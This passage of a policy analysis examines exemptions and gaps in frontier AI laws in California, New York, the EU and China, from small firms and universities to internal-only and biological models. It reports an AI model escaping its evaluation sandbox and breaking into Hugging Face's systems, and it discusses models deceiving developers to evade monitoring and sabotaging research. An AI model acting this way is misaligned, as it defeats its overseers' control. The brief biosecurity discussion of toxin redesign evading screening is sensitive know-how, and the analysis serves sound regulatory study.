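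It suits Composer 2 less well. Moonshot could hardly have predicted the results of training that used three times as much compute as its own, and Cursor was in a much better position to test them. A rule that left every duty with Moonshot would also work only if the law covered Kimi K2.5, and the American laws do not. The European approach fits this case better because it adds duties for the modifier without releasing the original provider. However, its one-third threshold still leaves the original provider responsible for smaller changes, even dangerous ones.

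## Exemptions for small firms, universities, governments and foreign developers

Cursor stays outside the American laws because of how it built Composer 2, but other developers escape some or all of a frontier law's duties because of who they are. SB 53 requires much less of a small company than of a large one, even if each trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations. New York's act exempts universities, and American and European laws both make allowances for governments. Foreign developers are seldom formally exempt, but regulators may have no practical way to enforce the law against them.

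### Small firms

SB 53 did not at first exempt small firms. In the version of 8 July 2025, anyone who had trained a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations was a "large developer" and was subject to every duty in the bill. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis from later that month, describes an amendment that added a second condition, annual revenue above $100 million. The condition was meant to spare startups, and the figure came from Anthropic's proposal for a transparency law. By September the threshold had risen to $500 million. The committee's analysis from that month, also titled *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), lists the increase among several changes that narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns".

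The same round of amendments created the lighter set of duties for frontier developers below the revenue threshold. The increase therefore helped medium-sized firms, while the smallest ended up with more duties than under the July amendment.

| Annual revenue of a firm that trains a model above 10^26 operations | Bill of 8 July 2025 | With the July amendment | As enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | Full duties | No duties | Lighter duties |
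| $300 million | Full duties | Full duties | Lighter duties |
| $700 million | Full duties | Full duties | Full duties |

Smaller frontier developers are exempt from most of the risk reporting required of large ones. Their transparency reports need only basic facts about the model, while large developers must add summaries of their risk assessments and explain how far outside evaluators were involved. Large developers must also send the state regular summaries of any assessment of the risks from using their models internally.

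SB 53 requires smaller frontier developers to report critical safety incidents, within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. But the deadline starts when a developer discovers an incident, and the law does not require smaller developers to look for incidents. For example, they must report a model that deceives them to get around monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, and a developer that does no monitoring is unlikely to notice this.

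A smaller developer that fails to report does not face the civil penalties in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*. The Attorney General might be able to use California's general law against unfair business practices instead. The whistleblower provisions have more force because an employee who wins a case against a frontier developer of any size can recover attorney's fees.

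Anthropic argued for small-firm relief in a letter that the committee quotes, saying that smaller companies are less likely to develop powerful models and should not bear unnecessary burdens. The first claim is true of companies in general, but SB 53's revenue test applies only to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. That threshold already excludes nearly all the small companies that were unlikely to build a powerful model, so revenue is probably a poor guide to how powerful the remaining developers' models are.

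The compute threshold also weakens the cost argument for exempting small firms. Suppose that writing a safety framework, testing against it and employing the necessary staff costs $5 million a year. A company that trains above the threshold has probably spent something like $100 million on computing for one model, so the safety work would add about 5 percent to that bill, even if it equaled half the company's annual revenue of $10 million. The argument for an exemption will become stronger as computing gets cheaper. If 10^26 operations cost $20 million, the same work would add 25 percent.

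Another reason to exempt small firms is that regulators have limited time and should spend it on the largest developers. Only a handful of developers have trained models with more than 10^26 operations, so exempting the small ones saves a regulator very little work, though it could save a lot if forecasts of more than 200 such models by 2030 are right.

None of these reasons makes a small developer's model safer. Z.ai had revenue of $105 million in 2025, and its GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos Preview on one hacking test. If Z.ai had trained a model using more than 10^26 operations in 2026, it would have had the full duties under the $100 million revenue threshold but only the lighter ones under the $500 million threshold.

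New York made a similar change for different reasons. According to Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026), the legislature first defined large developers by their spending on compute because most AI developers did not yet have significant revenue. In a memorandum quoted by Davis Wright Tremaine, Governor Hochul objected that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". Later amendments aligned the act with California's and introduced a revenue test, which the legislators had earlier had good reason to avoid. Uniform rules save companies work, but that is no evidence that a developer with little revenue is less dangerous.

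California also dropped a provision that would have made its gap easier to correct. The July bill would have required the Attorney General to tell the legislature promptly if less well-resourced developers, or those well behind the frontier, might create substantial catastrophic risk, and to propose a way of managing it. Covering those developers would still have required a new law. The enacted version keeps the finding that such a law may be needed, but it does not specifically require any official to report that risk and propose a response. The Department of Technology can still raise the issue in its yearly review of the definitions.

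Legislators can also reduce the burden on small firms without permanently exempting them. The July text of the federal FRONTIER Act gives a company at least 90 days after it first becomes a large frontier developer to publish its framework. A state could also require every frontier developer to protect its weights and test for a few severe dangers, and require audits and regular filings only from the larger ones. This would assign duties according to their cost and the harm they prevent, rather than exempting small firms from all the expensive ones.

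### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture is the tendency of rules to end up serving the companies they regulate, often by hindering their competitors. Amuse on X, an opinion newsletter, argued against the FRONTIER Act on these grounds in September 2026. It cites a Washington Examiner report that OpenAI's lobbyists were backing parts of the bill, and Vice President JD Vance's remark that he was uneasy about frontier companies asking for the rules.

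A rule can favor established companies even if nobody intended it to. A compliance department is largely a fixed cost, so a company with $5 billion in revenue can absorb it more easily than a lab of 12 engineers that has found a better way to train models. The established company can also wait out a delay or keep an auditor on retainer. If only a few auditors are qualified, the shortage can keep newcomers out as effectively as a ban, even though the law is the same for everyone.

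As a rough example, suppose 15 companies each need a yearly audit, only three teams can do the work, and each audit takes a team four months. The teams can complete nine audits a year, which leaves six companies without one. Those six will probably be the newest companies, since they have the least money and no existing relationship with an auditor.

The newsletter concedes that the bill's tiers protect very small firms. A laboratory of 12 engineers would almost certainly spend too little to need an annual audit, let alone a licensed assessor. The bill would also require Congress's audit office to review the market for assessors every year. The capture argument is therefore weaker as a claim about how this bill treats the smallest firms than as a claim about what could happen to a growing company, or to all small developers if later amendments lowered the thresholds.

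Emergency orders are a more immediate concern for small developers. The newsletter points out that an order to stop development could put a small company out of business before a court decided whether the order was justified, because investors and engineers would leave. It proposes early judicial review of such orders, published waiting times for audits, and a right to transfer valid evidence from one assessor to another. These changes would address the danger to competition without exempting any developer from the safety duties.

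Anthropic told California's legislators that without SB 53, laboratories with increasingly powerful models could face growing incentives to cut back on safety and disclosure to compete. A developer that tests carefully may release its model a month later than a rival that does not. A common rule removes some of that disadvantage, and to do so it should cover every serious competitor. Chris Lehane of OpenAI, in a September statement quoted by Amuse on X, wanted federal rules that would apply to the few well-funded companies with the strongest models and make power in the industry less concentrated.

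Both companies supported rules that would bind themselves and spare smaller firms, which is some evidence, though not very strong, against the simplest version of the capture story. Anthropic noted in its letter that SB 53 would formalise practices that it and many other frontier companies already followed, so the law would add little to their costs. Supporting relief for small firms also carries almost no risk for an established company while its small rivals are far behind, and it makes the accusation of capture harder to sustain.

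Other business groups opposed the relief. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations, CCIA and TechNet, argued that SB 53 should focus on a model's risk rather than its developer's size. They cited DeepSeek as a small company with a powerful model, and quoted the California Report on Frontier AI Policy, which warns that general thresholds based on the developer could miss key players. In the same passage, the report warns that a size test could also cover a huge company from another industry that is only exploring AI.

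The groups' point about risk is sound, but their example of DeepSeek does not support removing the revenue test. SB 53 still would not have covered DeepSeek, because its models were below the compute threshold. The groups wrote as if the bill ignored frontier developers with less than $500 million in revenue, but the amended text gave those developers the lighter duties. Their letter also asked for softer penalties and 60 days to correct violations. Wider coverage with weaker enforcement could suit large technology companies well.

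Companies can also use their influence to weaken a rule for everyone. Besides raising the revenue threshold, the changes made to satisfy SB 53's opponents removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. This benefited the largest developers as well as small ones. Anyone worried about regulatory capture should examine such changes as closely as the rules that incumbents support.

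Whether a provision raises newcomers' costs without reducing a danger is a better test than who supports it. A duty to protect model weights is clearly justified by this test, since a thief can misuse a newcomer's model too. New York's plan for funding its regulator is a less clear case. The amended RAISE Act, in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, makes large frontier developers pay "pro rata shares" of the regulator's expenses, but the section on these charges does not specify what the shares are in proportion to. If six companies split a $12 million budget equally, each would pay $2 million, which is 0.4 percent of revenue for a company earning $500 million and 0.01 percent for one earning $20 billion. A charge in proportion to revenue would raise the same money without favouring the larger company.

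### Universities

The RAISE Act has exempted universities since its early drafts, but the exemption has narrowed. In an early New York State Senate print, accredited colleges and universities were not "large developers" to the extent that they were engaging in academic research. The current text moves the exemption to a separate list of exceptions and limits it to academic research "regarding artificial intelligence models" by accredited institutions in New York State. A laboratory at MIT that deploys a frontier model in New York therefore cannot use the exemption, although one at Columbia can.

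The words "to the extent" limit the exemption to an activity. A university that trains a model for a research project has no duties for that work, but it probably would have duties if it sold access to the same model. It is less clear whether the exemption covers researchers who publish the weights alongside a paper, because publication is a normal part of academic research but would also make the model available to anyone who wanted to misuse it.

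A second exception covers Empire AI, a state-backed consortium through which New York research institutions share computing power. This exception isn't limited to academic research, so the consortium itself would apparently still be exempt if it trained a frontier model and let companies use it.

The act does not explain these exceptions, but one likely reason is that academic research has public benefits and universities have little money for compliance. They also have far less computing power than the leading companies. A university with 1,000 Nvidia H100 chips, running them at the efficiency Meta achieved for Llama 3.1, would need about eight years to reach 10^26 operations:

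10^26 ÷ (1,000 × 10^15 × 0.4) ≈ 2.5 × 10^8 seconds

The exemption therefore probably benefits no university at present. A university can still build a capable model with less compute. At the same efficiency, those 1,000 chips would take about half an hour to make one pass through the examples that DeepSeek used to distil R1 into a smaller model. But the resulting model would fall far below the threshold, so its developer would have no duties under the RAISE Act even without an academic exemption.

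The university exemption could matter more if computing becomes much cheaper, if states build larger shared clusters, or if a court decides that a university's fine-tuned model inherits the compute of its base. In those cases, the reason for the exemption would be a poor guide to the risk. Researchers may have better motives than companies and often have less reason to rush a product to market, but university networks are usually more open than company networks, and someone who steals a model's weights may not share the researchers' motives.

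Joint projects are another possible way around the rule. Suppose a company pays a New York university to train a model with 2 × 10^26 operations as academic research, and then buys all the rights to it. Under the early print, a buyer that acquired the full intellectual property rights became the large developer, but the definitions in the current text have no such clause. The company could argue that it never trained the model. However, New York defines a "person" to include a group acting in concert, which might defeat that argument if the company had helped to plan the training.

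SB 53's definitions contain no academic exemption. A university that trained a frontier model could fall in the upper tier, which covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Stanford, for example, takes in far more than that from tuition, research grants and other sources. California's main help for universities is CalCompute, a public computing cluster that the act assigns a consortium to plan. If legislators want academic researchers to do more with advanced models, providing computers is likely to help more than exempting them from a law whose computing threshold they cannot reach.

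### Governments and armed forces

Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act excludes AI systems placed on the market, put into service or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exclusion depends on the purpose and covers any type of organisation, including private defence contractors. If an army later lends such a system to a police force for ordinary law enforcement, the exclusion no longer applies. A company that sells the same model to the military and the public must still meet its duties for the civilian product.

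The wording refers to AI systems, not general-purpose AI models. A contractor that trains a large model only for a defence ministry might still fall outside the Act's rules for such models, since they generally apply when a provider places a model on the EU market. But the text leaves some doubt about whether those rules cover a model that a contractor offers to several governments.

The Act's preamble justifies the exclusion mainly on the grounds that member states are responsible for national security and that public international law governs the use of lethal force. These are serious reasons for the EU not to regulate its members' armies, but they don't show that a military model is less dangerous. International law has few rules on how an army should protect model weights or check whether a model will evade its operators' control, so each government has to make its own.

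American laws use a narrower exclusion. SB 53, the RAISE Act and the July text of the FRONTIER Act all define "catastrophic risk" to exclude risks from "lawful activity of the federal government". A large frontier developer that sells a model to the Air Force must still publish a safety framework and report on the model, but it need not assess the risk that the Air Force will lawfully use the model to kill people. It must also consider whether a foreign spy might steal the model from the company and use it in a cyberattack, because that would not be a lawful federal activity.

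Some incidents involving the government must also be reported despite the exclusion. SB 53 requires developers to report any loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or injury, whether or not the incident meets the law's definition of catastrophic risk. A company might therefore have to report a fatal malfunction during a military exercise. Its federal contract could override this duty, because SB 53 gives way where the two strictly conflict.

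For the states, this exclusion has a constitutional basis, because a state generally cannot regulate the federal government's operations. Congress can, so the same wording in the FRONTIER Act needs another justification. One is secrecy, since a public description of the dangers a military model poses could help an enemy, and existing military and congressional oversight may be better suited to classified work. This supports keeping the documents secret but is a weaker reason for not requiring the assessments at all, because Congress could require a classified version for a committee or an inspector general.

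New York has a wider gap for models that a government trains itself. The RAISE Act's definition of a "person" ends with "any other nongovernmental organization", so a government agency is probably not a person and therefore cannot be a frontier developer. A federal laboratory could train a model with 3 × 10^26 operations and have no duties under the act, while a company that trained an identical model would have all of them if it earned enough. The laboratory might well have better guards and more careful staff, but those would be the result of other rules, not the act.

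### Foreign developers

Frontier laws usually cover foreign developers in principle. The RAISE Act applies to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York ...", wherever the company has its headquarters. Deploying a model means making it available for others to use, modify or copy, so a Chinese company that let New Yorkers download its weights would probably have deployed the model there. The FRONTIER Act would cover developers operating in interstate or foreign commerce. The EU AI Act applies to providers outside the EU that place general-purpose models on its market, and many of these providers must appoint a representative in the EU.

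Enforcement is much harder. A state can sue a foreign company, but it has to establish that its courts have jurisdiction and then collect any penalty. Courts generally do not enforce another country's public penalties, so a judgment against a company with no American assets may be worth little. The European Commission can fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, but it faces the same problem if the provider has no office, money or paying customers in Europe.

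Chinese developers differ in how exposed they are to American enforcement. Alibaba has shares listed in New York and runs data centres in the United States, so it has a lot to lose from ignoring an American court. It also earns far more than $500 million a year and would be a large frontier developer if it trained a model above 10^26 operations. A company that only publishes weights and runs its own service from China would be much harder to reach. Regulators cannot recall copies of a model that people have already downloaded, even if they order the company to withdraw it from sale.

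A regulator could try to influence a foreign developer through the American cloud companies that host its model, since they have local offices and paying customers. But a host that did not train the model is not a frontier developer under the state laws, so legislators would need to give hosts separate duties, such as checking whether the developer had published a safety framework. That would give a foreign developer a commercial reason to comply, although people could still run the model on their own computers.

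Chinese developers' public commitments are hard to compare with American ones. In October 2025, the Carnegie Endowment noted that DeepSeek's latest models fell below SB 53's compute threshold. It also cited American government tests that found the models far more vulnerable than similar American ones to hijacking, in which hidden instructions redirect a model, and to jailbreaking, in which a user gets past its refusals. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 are probably below the threshold too, so a lack of SB 53 documents for these models would not show that their developers had ignored the law.

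The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary route for showing compliance with the AI Act, could provide better evidence because the EU's thresholds are lower. The first list of signatories, which the Commission published in August 2025, included Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI but no large Chinese developer. Companies can sign later, or comply with the Act without signing.

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Policy Engagement on AI Safety Regulations* (2025) reports that DeepSeek helped draft a voluntary Chinese standard on security requirements for generative AI services. The standard covers training data, model safety and safety assessment, but it does not mention frontier AI risks. Complying with it would be some evidence that a developer takes care, but not that it had tested whether its model could help with biological weapons or escape control.

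Courts cannot easily reach foreign developers, which limits enforcement in practice but does not make their models safer. Weak enforcement may also put domestic companies at a disadvantage if their duties become burdensome. Under SB 53 that disadvantage is small, because the covered companies already did most of what the act requires. It would be much larger under a law that made American developers wait months for approval while their customers could download a comparable Chinese model immediately.

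## Exemptions for open weights, internal use, research and specialised models

The EU AI Act gives some relief to developers that publish their models' weights, as Moonshot and Z.ai do, regardless of who they are or where they are based. Other limits on frontier laws depend on whether anyone outside the company uses the model, what the company built it for, or how wide a range of tasks it can do.

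### Open weights

A provider of a general-purpose AI model in the EU must normally write technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. A provider from outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. Article 53(2), reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 53*, waives the first two duties for a model with a free and open-source licence if its provider publishes the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. Article 54 waives the representative requirement on the same conditions.

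In its guidelines, the European Commission justifies the relief on the grounds that open models help research and economic growth, and that a provider that has published its model has already been fairly transparent about it. But publishing weights reveals little about the training data, so the duties on copyright and the data summary remain. The Commission's AI Office has begun to enforce these duties. In August 2026 it sent formal requests to more than 30 companies that had not published a summary or joined its informal talks, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

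The licence must let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model without paying. The guidelines apply this strictly.

| Term of the licence or release | Can the provider still get the relief? |
|---|---|
| Users must credit the developer | Yes |
| Users may not apply the model where it would seriously endanger public safety | Yes, if the restriction is proportionate |
| The developer sells optional support or a premium version | Yes |
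| Only research or non-commercial use is free | No |
| Companies with very many users need separate permission | No |
| Users must hand over personal data for more than security checks | No |

The smallest Llama 3.1 model has 8 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens. This took roughly 7 × 10^23 operations, which makes it a general-purpose model well below the systemic-risk threshold. But it does not qualify for the open-source exemption, because Meta's licence requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for permission. Excluding models with such restrictions makes sense if the aim is to reward developers for sharing, but the restrictions have little to do with how dangerous a model is. Someone planning a cyberattack can download the model and ignore the licence, whether or not it is restricted.

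Open-source models lose this relief when they have systemic risk. The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that they then carry the same additional duties as closed models, including assessing and reducing severe risks. Transparency can reasonably replace some paperwork, but it can't replace testing whether a model could help someone develop a weapon.

Open weights still allow useful public scrutiny. The British and American government institutes and the security company Irregular could test Kimi and GLM models on their own terms because the weights were public. A hospital or bank can also use an open model to look for flaws in its own software without sending the code to anyone. But outsiders cannot learn from the weights what the developer found in its own tests. The documentation that Article 53(2) waives includes the testing process and evaluation results. The Commission's reason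 for keeping the copyright duties also applies to this part of the documentation, so the exemption seems somewhat too broad even for models without systemic risk.

Since August 2026 the Commission has had the power to order a provider to recall a model from the market, but a recall cannot reach copies already downloaded. Scrutiny after release is less useful for the same reason. When researchers find a flaw in ordinary open-source software, most users want to install the fix, but an attacker has no reason to replace a dangerous model with a safer version. Testing is therefore most valuable before publication.

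Training compute largely determines which models lose the relief. Kimi K3 probably took about 1.6 × 10^25 operations to train and would lose the relief. GLM-5.3, despite its hacking ability, may have taken less than 10^25 and could keep the relief if its licence qualifies, unless the Commission designates it as a systemic risk.

A function-based rewrite would cover anyone who makes a capable model's weights available for download, whatever the licence or price. It could require the developer to test the model before publication, including a version fine-tuned to remove its safeguards. Legislators would still need a filter to exclude the great majority of published models, which are small and harmless. The rule would also cover firms that modify open-weight models, once they publish the result. The Llama and Kimi licences would then not affect safety duties, though a generous licence could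 still reduce a developer's paperwork.

### Models used only inside the company

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) quotes OpenAI's technical report, which found that an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role. According to *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI had seen models escaping their sandbox, the closed test environment, in late May and had let the evaluation run. Andrš and Constantin both ask whether the EU's rules cover a model used only internally.

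The AI Act applies to a general-purpose model once its provider places it on the market, which means supplying it in the EU for the first time, for distribution or use, in the course of a commercial activity. On a literal reading, a company that keeps a model to itself has not placed it on the market. For AI systems, which combine a model with other software, the Act has a second trigger, "putting into service", which expressly includes a provider's own use. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that amendments in July 2026 kept this difference.

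Pistillo (2025), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, finds it more persuasive to read the Act as covering general-purpose models that a company uses only in-house. To do much useful work, a model needs software around it, such as tools for running code and access to the company's files. Under Recital 97 of the Act's preamble, a provider that builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service has also placed the model on the market. Pistillo adds that, read literally, the Act could oddly cover in-house systems built on narrow, weaker models but not those built on the most capable general ones.

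Recital 97 also exempts models used in purely internal processes, provided that these processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that a model with systemic risk cannot use this exemption. Under the 2025 guidelines, a model counts as placed on the market if, for example, it is used for internal processes that are essential to a product or that affect people's rights in the EU.

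The EU's AI Act therefore probably covers a systemic-risk model that a laboratory's staff in Paris use every day. The argument has two weaknesses. First, a preamble can help a court interpret an article but cannot override it, and the article on scope refers to models only when a provider places them on the market. Second, if only researchers in San Francisco use a model, it is hard to see how the laboratory has supplied it on the EU market. Pistillo points out that the Act also covers foreign systems whose output is used in the EU, so sending the model's research results to a European office might bring it under the Act. However, that provision concerns systems rather than models.

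The EU's voluntary Code of Practice comes closer to dealing with internal use. Signatories agree to assess systemic risks throughout a model's lifecycle, including before release, and the code lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of such risk. But the code cannot bring a model within the Act's scope. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) also notes that companies must submit the detailed reports on a model's capabilities when they place it on the market. For a model used only internally, the regulator mainly receives the company's general safety framework and reports of serious incidents.

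California's SB 53 addresses internal use more explicitly. A large frontier developer's framework must describe how the developer manages catastrophic risk from using its own models, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. The developer must review its risk assessments before it deploys a model or uses it "extensively" inside the company. It must also send the state confidential summaries of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. New York has nearly identical provisions.

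Kwon and Casper criticise both states for leaving "extensively" undefined. The word could refer to the number of employees who use a model, the number of hours it runs, or how much the company relies on the model's work. The company also decides which changes require new disclosures, so it could treat a month of daily training and new tools as a series of minor changes, even if together they made the model much more capable. The company should report any such gain in its next quarterly summary, but the state receives only the summary, not the test results behind it.

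The Hugging Face break-in shows that California's SB 53 is clearer than the EU's rules about which models it covers, but narrower about which incidents count. SB 53 covers an internal model if its developer has used enough compute, but it treats loss of control as an incident only if someone is killed or injured. A break-in that hurt nobody would probably not qualify, although the company might have to report it if the model had also deceived its developer in a dangerous way. The EU's AI Office treats serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model, including cyberattacks, as serious incidents whether or not anyone is injured.

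A rule triggered by sale misses the period when only the developer has the model. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it. Pistillo cites an early 2026 finding by the evaluator METR that companies' best internal models were about two months ahead of their public ones on average. Even in two months, a thief or a model that sabotages research could do serious damage.

The strongest model may also never go on sale. AlphaEvolve, a coding agent that Google DeepMind built from its Gemini models, made Google's data centres more efficient and improved the training of those same models. A company could use a much stronger system in this way and sell only the resulting models, which would then partly be the work of a system that no regulator had examined.

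Distillation widens the gap. Suppose a laboratory trains a large model with 5 × 10^26 operations and uses it only for its own research in California. It then distils that model into a small one, trained with 4 × 10^24 operations, and sells the small one in Europe. The European Commission does not count the computing used to train the large model towards the small model's total. The small model could therefore stay below the systemic-risk threshold, while the large one might be outside the Act. SB 53 would still cover the laboratory because of the large model.

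There are reasons to regulate internal use more lightly than sale. A company knows who its employees are and can monitor what they do, and a rule covering every experiment would slow ordinary research, including safety research. But internal models often have fewer safeguards than public ones. Kwon and Casper describe "helpful-only" versions that comply with any request, and internal systems that can change code or start training runs. Outsiders also cannot report problems with a model they cannot access.

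A function-based rewrite could replace "extensively" with a list of specific activities. The duties might begin when a company lets a model change its production code, launch training runs, monitor other models or act for long periods without human approval. This would cover AlphaEvolve and any successor but leave out a researcher who asks an unreleased model a few questions. The rewrite should also cover tests of dangerous abilities, because an evaluation may not count as internal "use", and OpenAI's trouble seems to have begun during one.

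The wording would not solve the problem of detection. Regulators can ask for records only if they know whom to ask and have some idea of what exists. New York's disclosure statements will help them know whom to ask, but developers do not have to list their internal models in them. Requiring developers to add a confidential list of every internal model above the compute threshold would be a fairly small burden.

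### Research and China's public-service trigger

The EU AI Act has two exclusions for research. Article 2(6) excludes models and systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market or a system goes into service. The first exclusion can last as long as the model or system exists, while the second ends when the provider starts to use or sell it.

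The first exclusion does not cover a chatbot that chemists happen to use in their research, because its developer built it for other purposes too. The Act's preamble also separates scientific research from "product-oriented" research but defines neither. Pistillo looks to European chemicals law for the distinction. That law applies lighter rules to scientific research done under controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance a year, and it puts work to develop a product or scale up production in a separate category.

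By analogy, a small model trained to deceive people so that researchers can study deception in the laboratory would qualify as science. So might a model trained to help researchers understand the inner workings of neural networks. A model that a company uses to improve its next commercial model would not qualify, because that research is aimed at a product. This reading would prevent a laboratory from calling all its internal work science, but no court has yet confirmed it.

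Chemicals law limits its research exemption by quantity as well as purpose, but the AI Act's research exclusion has no comparable limit on scale. On the wording of Article 2(6), a non-profit institute could train a model with 10^26 operations purely for science and stay outside the Act, even if the model could write working cyberattacks. Few research groups can afford to train such a model today, which is probably why the omission has attracted little attention.

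The European Commission also left out much academic work when it raised its draft threshold for general-purpose models to 10^23 operations. Its examples of models below that level came from non-commercial groups and were used only for research, so it considered them unrepresentative of the models the Act should cover.

China's main rules on generative AI, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, have been in force since August 2023. They apply to services that generate text, images, audio, video or other content for the public in mainland China. Article 2 expressly excludes companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use the technology without offering it to that public. A Chinese laboratory can therefore train a model of any size and use it for its own research without being subject to the measures.

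Once a company offers a public service, some duties also cover how it developed the model. For example, its training data must come from lawful sources. If the service could influence public opinion, it needs a security assessment, and the company must file details of its algorithms with the authorities. Providing access through a programming interface can also count as a service. It is less clear how the measures treat a company that only publishes weights and leaves others to run the model.

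This trigger suits the 2023 measures, which mainly concern what people in China can read and see. A model that never answers a member of the public cannot spread banned content. The trigger suits a frontier law much less well, because a model can be stolen, escape control or be misused by an insider without being offered to the public. Other Chinese laws may apply to some of these dangers, but the 2023 measures do not cover them.

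A function-based rewrite of either research rule would cover training or operating a model with dangerous capabilities, regardless of who did it or why. It could exempt research that met conditions on scale and containment, much as chemicals law does. For example, the exemption might cover models trained with fewer than 10^25 operations and kept on an isolated network. It would end if the researchers published the weights or connected the model to the internet. A university studying a small deceptive model would keep its exemption, but a company or institute running a frontier-scale model on an ordinary network would lose it.

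### Specialised models

Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the structure of proteins and other molecules. Pistillo cites it as an example of a model that a company uses internally but that is not general-purpose. Lawmakers deliberately exclude specialised models from laws for general-purpose ones, usually with good reason. The European Commission gives as examples models that play chess, forecast the weather or sharpen images.

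Biological design models are harder to dismiss. They learn from the sequences of DNA, RNA or proteins, much as a language model learns from text, and can propose new sequences. One of the largest is Evo 2, which the Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation in California, released with open weights in 2025. It has 40 billion parameters and learned from about 9.3 trillion units of DNA, so the usual formula gives:

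6 × (4 × 10^10) × (9.3 × 10^12) ≈ 2.2 × 10^24 operations

| Rule | Test | Result for Evo 2 |
|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose model | Over 10^23 operations, and generates language, or images or video from text | Enough compute, but the wrong kind of output |
| EU, systemic risk | A general-purpose model, presumed above 10^25 | Not covered |
| California, New York and Illinois | A general foundation model above 10^26 | Not covered |
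| President Biden's 2023 order, since revoked | Over 10^23 operations, mainly on biological sequence data | Covered by a reporting duty |

The EU's output test is only indicative, so the Commission could treat a biological model as general-purpose if it performed a wide range of distinct tasks, though designing many kinds of protein probably would not be enough. The Act's criteria for systemic risk mention biological sequences as a type of input or output, but the Commission can apply those criteria only to general-purpose models. SB 53 similarly includes expert-level help with a biological weapon in its definition of catastrophic risk, but its definition of a foundation model excludes models made only for biology, however much compute they use.

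Recent evidence shows that these models can do things that matter for biological security, though it does not show that they let an amateur build a weapon. In September 2025, researchers from the Arc Institute and Stanford reported that they had used Evo models to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, 16 of which worked in the laboratory. These viruses do not infect people, and Evo 2's developers left viruses that infect animals and plants out of its training data. That precaution is weaker with open weights, since someone with enough skill could train the model on the missing sequences.

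Microsoft researchers and their colleagues published a more direct warning in *Science* in October 2025. They used AI protein-design tools to rewrite the sequences of toxins and other dangerous proteins, and found that the software DNA suppliers use to screen orders missed many of the new versions. After suppliers improved the software, it caught most of them. The researchers did not make the proteins, so the study did not show that any of them would work as a weapon.

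*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) qualifies such results by noting that how much a model helps depends on the user's expertise, access to laboratories and equipment for making DNA, and the quality of screening. The review recommends concentrating on nearer and more testable threats, including AI help with evading screening, the assembly of dangerous sequences from fragments made on benchtop machines, and automated laboratories that can carry out narrow procedures. It also warns that indiscriminate limits would hold back vaccines, diagnostics and disease tracking, which protect people from biological attacks.

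Most proposals for these models are selective. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI regulation, discusses identifying the biological tools that could do the most harm and requiring risk assessments and safeguards for them. One safeguard would be to give unrestricted access only to researchers with relevant expertise. The study also suggests preparing society for wider access, since the limits may not last. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 instead called for federally funded institutions to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders and customers.

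Screening regulates the making of DNA, so it works whether the customer designed a sequence with Evo 2, a chatbot or a textbook. It is probably the better safeguard against an amateur, who would have to order the DNA. It is less effective against a laboratory with its own synthesis machines, or when a design is so unfamiliar that the software does not recognise the danger.

A function-based rewrite would cover developers of models that can perform specified hazardous tasks, such as redesigning a toxin to escape screening or predicting which mutations would help a virus spread between people. It would apply to both biological and general-purpose models with these abilities, but not to weather or chess models. Compute could help regulators decide which models to test, but the threshold in Biden's order would probably have missed AlphaFold 3, which by outside estimates took fewer than 10^23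 operations to train. A short list of hazardous tasks, kept up to date by biologists, would be a better guide to which models need testing. Extending the definition of "general-purpose" to include Evo 2 would subject it to rules on copyright summaries and documentation for app developers, which have little to do with pathogens.

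## Whether exemptions defeat the purpose of the rule

Evo 2, a specialised model that no frontier law covers, fits a warning in California Governor Gavin Newsom's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024). Newsom argued that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

### The argument in steps

Newsom was describing a gap, since SB 1047's definition never reached the smaller models. The same argument applies to exemptions, and it has four steps:

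1. The rule exists because models with a certain capability can cause catastrophic harm.
2. An exempt model has that capability.
3. So the exemption leaves the danger in place.
4. So the rule fails to achieve its purpose.

The second step was a prediction in 2024. There is now good evidence for it in some kinds of hacking, where models trained with far less compute than the American threshold have performed nearly as well as the leading models. The evidence for biological weapons is weaker.

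The third step is ambiguous. If "the danger" means the danger that the exempt model poses, the step is true, but the rule may still have removed most of the danger that other models pose. If it means the total danger, the step needs the further premise that the harm prevented at covered developers will happen at the exempt one instead. Sometimes it will, depending on the kind of harm.

Even a sound version of the argument would not show whether to widen the rule or drop it. Newsom wrote that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but his veto left models of every size uncovered.

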